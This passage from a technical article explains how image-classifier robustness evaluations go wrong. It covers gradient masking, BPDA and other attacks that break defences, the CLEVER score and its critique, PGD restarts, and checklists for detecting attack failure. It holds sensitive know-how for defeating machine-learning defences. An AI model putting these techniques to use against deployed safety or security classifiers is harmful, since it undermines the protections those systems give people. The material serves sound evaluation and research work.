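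| PixelDefend | a long "purification" computation | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into six 1s followed by four 0s. A small change to the pixel usually leaves this string unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump between 0 and 1 with a ramp when computing gradients. Under the resulting attack, an adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding had 30% accuracy, compared with 47% for a network with adversarial training alone. The researchers suggest that the attack used to train the first network was too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

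A third problem, illustrated by PixelDefend, is that a long computation can shrink or inflate the gradient. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, only about 10⁻³⁰ of it remains. Defense-GAN also cleans its input through a long computation. It was the one defence that the attacks broke only partially, succeeding on 45% of MNIST images.

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below the level claimed in the original papers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more defences, published between 2018 and 2020. According to the paper, adversarial training still holds up in experiments, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images and does not protect against other kinds of perturbation.

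*Auto-ART* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that some settings of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, also mask gradients and inflate measured robustness. It cites another finding that, in evaluations of defences that clean images with diffusion models, the attack software had computed the gradients incorrectly.

### CLEVER and its critique

Weng and colleagues designed the CLEVER score to estimate a lower bound on the true distance without running an attack. CLEVER draws batches of random points within a radius R of the input and computes the dual norm of the margin's gradient at each point. It keeps the largest value from each batch and fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit. This fitted limit is the estimate of the greatest slope, K. The score is g(x) / K or R, whichever is smaller.

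For the example network with input 0.1 and R = 2, the sampled slopes have absolute values of 0, 1 and 2. The estimate of K should be about 2 and the score about 0.55, which matches the proved bound.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) adds a staircase like the one above to a model. Every sampled slope is then zero, so CLEVER's estimate of K is zero and its score is R. In the example, the score would be 2, more than twice the true distance of 0.9.

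CLEVER's theory assumes a function without jumps, so Goodfellow also considers a staircase with steep ramps in place of the jumps. Suppose each ramp takes up a millionth of a step in the one-input network. With the 204,800 samples per score that Weng and colleagues used in one experiment, there is about an 81% chance that every sample would land on a flat part. If one did land on a ramp, the slope there would be a million or more, and the score would be a valid lower bound but too close to zero to be useful.

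Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that a user who knows the model can avoid the problem. CLEVER uses logits, so softmax saturation does not affect it, and BPDA can handle a staircase function. They tested CLEVER with BPDA on an ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients. With the runner-up class as the target, masking no longer raised the average score, which was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with fewer colour levels and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

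However, the score is still not a guarantee with BPDA. In the example network with rounding, the input 1.05 rounds to 1.1, so the margin is 0.1. With R = 0.5, every slope that BPDA computes has absolute value 1, and the score is 0.1. But any input just above 1.1 rounds to 1.2, so the true distance is only 0.05. Goodfellow also points out that rounding errors inside a computer can have the same effect as a staircase, and CLEVER's output does not show when this happens.

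### When many restarts agree

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether gradient search gets stuck at poor solutions. They started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points in a fixed l-infinity ball around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, typically about as far apart as random points in the ball, but for each image and network the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

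*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) conjectures that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher losses than PGD, but accepts that isolated higher maxima may exist. If the starting points that lead to such a maximum make up a millionth of the ball, 100,000 random restarts have about a 90% chance of missing it. Repeated runs may also give similar results because random starting points can produce nearly identical network outputs, a suggestion cited in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

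Even if PGD had found the highest loss in the ball, that would not be enough to locate the closest boundary point. In another one-input network, with the input at 0, the margin starts at 1. To the right, it falls steadily, crosses zero at 0.8 and reaches −0.25 at 1. To the left, it falls faster, crosses zero at −0.3 and levels off at a margin of −0.25. Within a radius of 1, every run that starts away from 0 ends with a margin of −0.25, so all these runs reach the same loss. But a run that ends on the right leads back to a boundary point at distance 0.8, while the closest is at distance 0.3.

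Points with similar losses can also lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary. In the original example network with input 0.1 and radius 1.0, runs that go right end with a cross-entropy loss of 0.64 and find no adversarial example, while runs that go left end with a loss of 0.80 and find one.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, found a related problem when comparing small adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST. During a PGD attack, the networks had similar average loss curves but substantially different accuracy. The number of attack steps before each image's predicted class changed distinguished the networks better.

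### A search that does not follow the slope

In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein search the linear regions of a ReLU network directly. Their attack starts from training images of other classes and uses bisection to find a point on the decision boundary between each image and the input. It then picks random points near the best boundary point so far, solves for the closest adversarial example in each point's linear region, and keeps any improvement. On MNIST it examined up to 500 regions from each of five starts. The attack is "gradient-free" in that it doesn't use gradient descent, though it uses derivatives to describe each region.

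They tested it on the adversarially trained MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had released as a public challenge. The table shows the share of 500 test images that the network still classified correctly at several Euclidean radii.

| Radius | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Linear-region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
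| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |

At radius 2.0, PGD with 10,000 restarts failed to find an existing adversarial example for at least half of the images. Even a search with thousands of restarts can therefore badly overestimate robustness in a norm for which the network was not trained. This does not contradict the restart experiment, which used l-infinity balls, matching the norm used in training. It is unclear from these figures whether the gradients were masked or the searches stopped at poor local solutions.

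The gap was much smaller on other models. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack did slightly better on average than the linear-region search, and on an MNIST network trained against Euclidean attacks, PGD with restarts sometimes did better by several points. The linear-region search took 150 hours to attack 500 CIFAR-10 images on one GPU, compared with 55 hours for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 18 hours for PGD at a single radius.

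### Warning signs

An attack with more information or more freedom should do at least as well as one with less. Athalye and colleagues list five results that violate this expectation and therefore suggest masking:

- A single gradient step works better than many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients works better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on size fails on some images.
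- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger radius does not increase the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in the paper that introduced it, where adversarial examples made on a different model lowered its accuracy to 67% and the gradient attack lowered it only to 80%. AutoAttack includes a search that doesn't use gradients, partly to catch such cases. In the example network, a search from −0.1 fails at every radius, so it shows the third and fifth signs.

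Researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as evidence that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give the counterexample of Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the signs. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. Under PGD at a radius of 4/255, accuracy was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which offers a longer checklist, had already warned that its items were neither necessary nor sufficient.

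Other tests examine the gradient itself. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images before classifying them, replaced one defence's gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, which suggests that the real gradient contained little information. *DRIFT* (2025) compares computed slopes with the change in loss over a short distance. For the staircase network at 0.15, the computed slope is 0, but the average slope between −0.05 and 0.35 is −1, which reveals the masking. The margin does not change between 0.14 and 0.16, so a test over that distance would not detect the masking.

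Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turn such checks into six automatic tests, each with a remedy.

| Failure | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | gradient is zero or causes an error | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | loss varies by 10% or more on average within 0.001 of the input | EOT |
| Discarded success | an earlier point was adversarial but the last is not | return the best point |
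| Unfinished search | at least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps | more or larger steps |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | result fools a simplified model but not the real one | include the whole defence |
| Search stuck in a flat region | attack with no size limit fails | change the loss |

"Indicators of Attack Failure" reports that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries can discard successful adversarial examples found during the search. The paper also notes that a stronger attack may still succeed when all six of its tests for attack failure detect no problem.

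The six tests cannot detect an inferior local minimum. In the example network, PGD started at 0.1 with a radius of 1.0 has a steady gradient and converges, but it misses the adversarial examples on the left. With no limit on perturbation size, it succeeds by reaching 1.2, so none of the tests gives a warning.

An evaluation can also miss weak points because it tests only ordinary images. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026), Jung and Szyller relabelled 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images before adversarial training, choosing images that were probably near a boundary. They then attacked the relabelled images that the network had learned to classify under the new label. PGD restored the original label for 91.1% of these, compared with the usual attack success rate of 36.8% on ordinary images. The relabelled images were designed to be easy targets,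 so the gap does not mean that the usual figure is wrong for ordinary images.

### Restoring a useful search

The right remedy for zero gradients depends on their cause. If the softmax has saturated, the attack can use the margin between logits as its loss instead of a probability. *Busting the Paper Ballot* used a loss of this type to overcome zero gradients. A logit margin would not help on the flat stretch of the example network, where the logits do not change.

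A smooth substitute can help there by supplying a direction, but that direction may lead to the wrong minimum. If the attack computes gradients as if each ReLU were log(1 + exp(10z)) / 10, the slope at −0.1 is 0.27, so the search moves left and reaches −0.8, the closest boundary point. From −0.03, the same substitute sends the search right, to 1.2, even though −0.8 is closer.

The Brendel-Bethge attack and the linear-region search avoid the flat stretch by starting from an input that the model already misclassifies. But the starting point determines which minimum the search reaches. For the input −0.1, a start at −1.0 leads to −0.8, and a start at 1.5 leads to 1.2, which is almost twice as far from the input.
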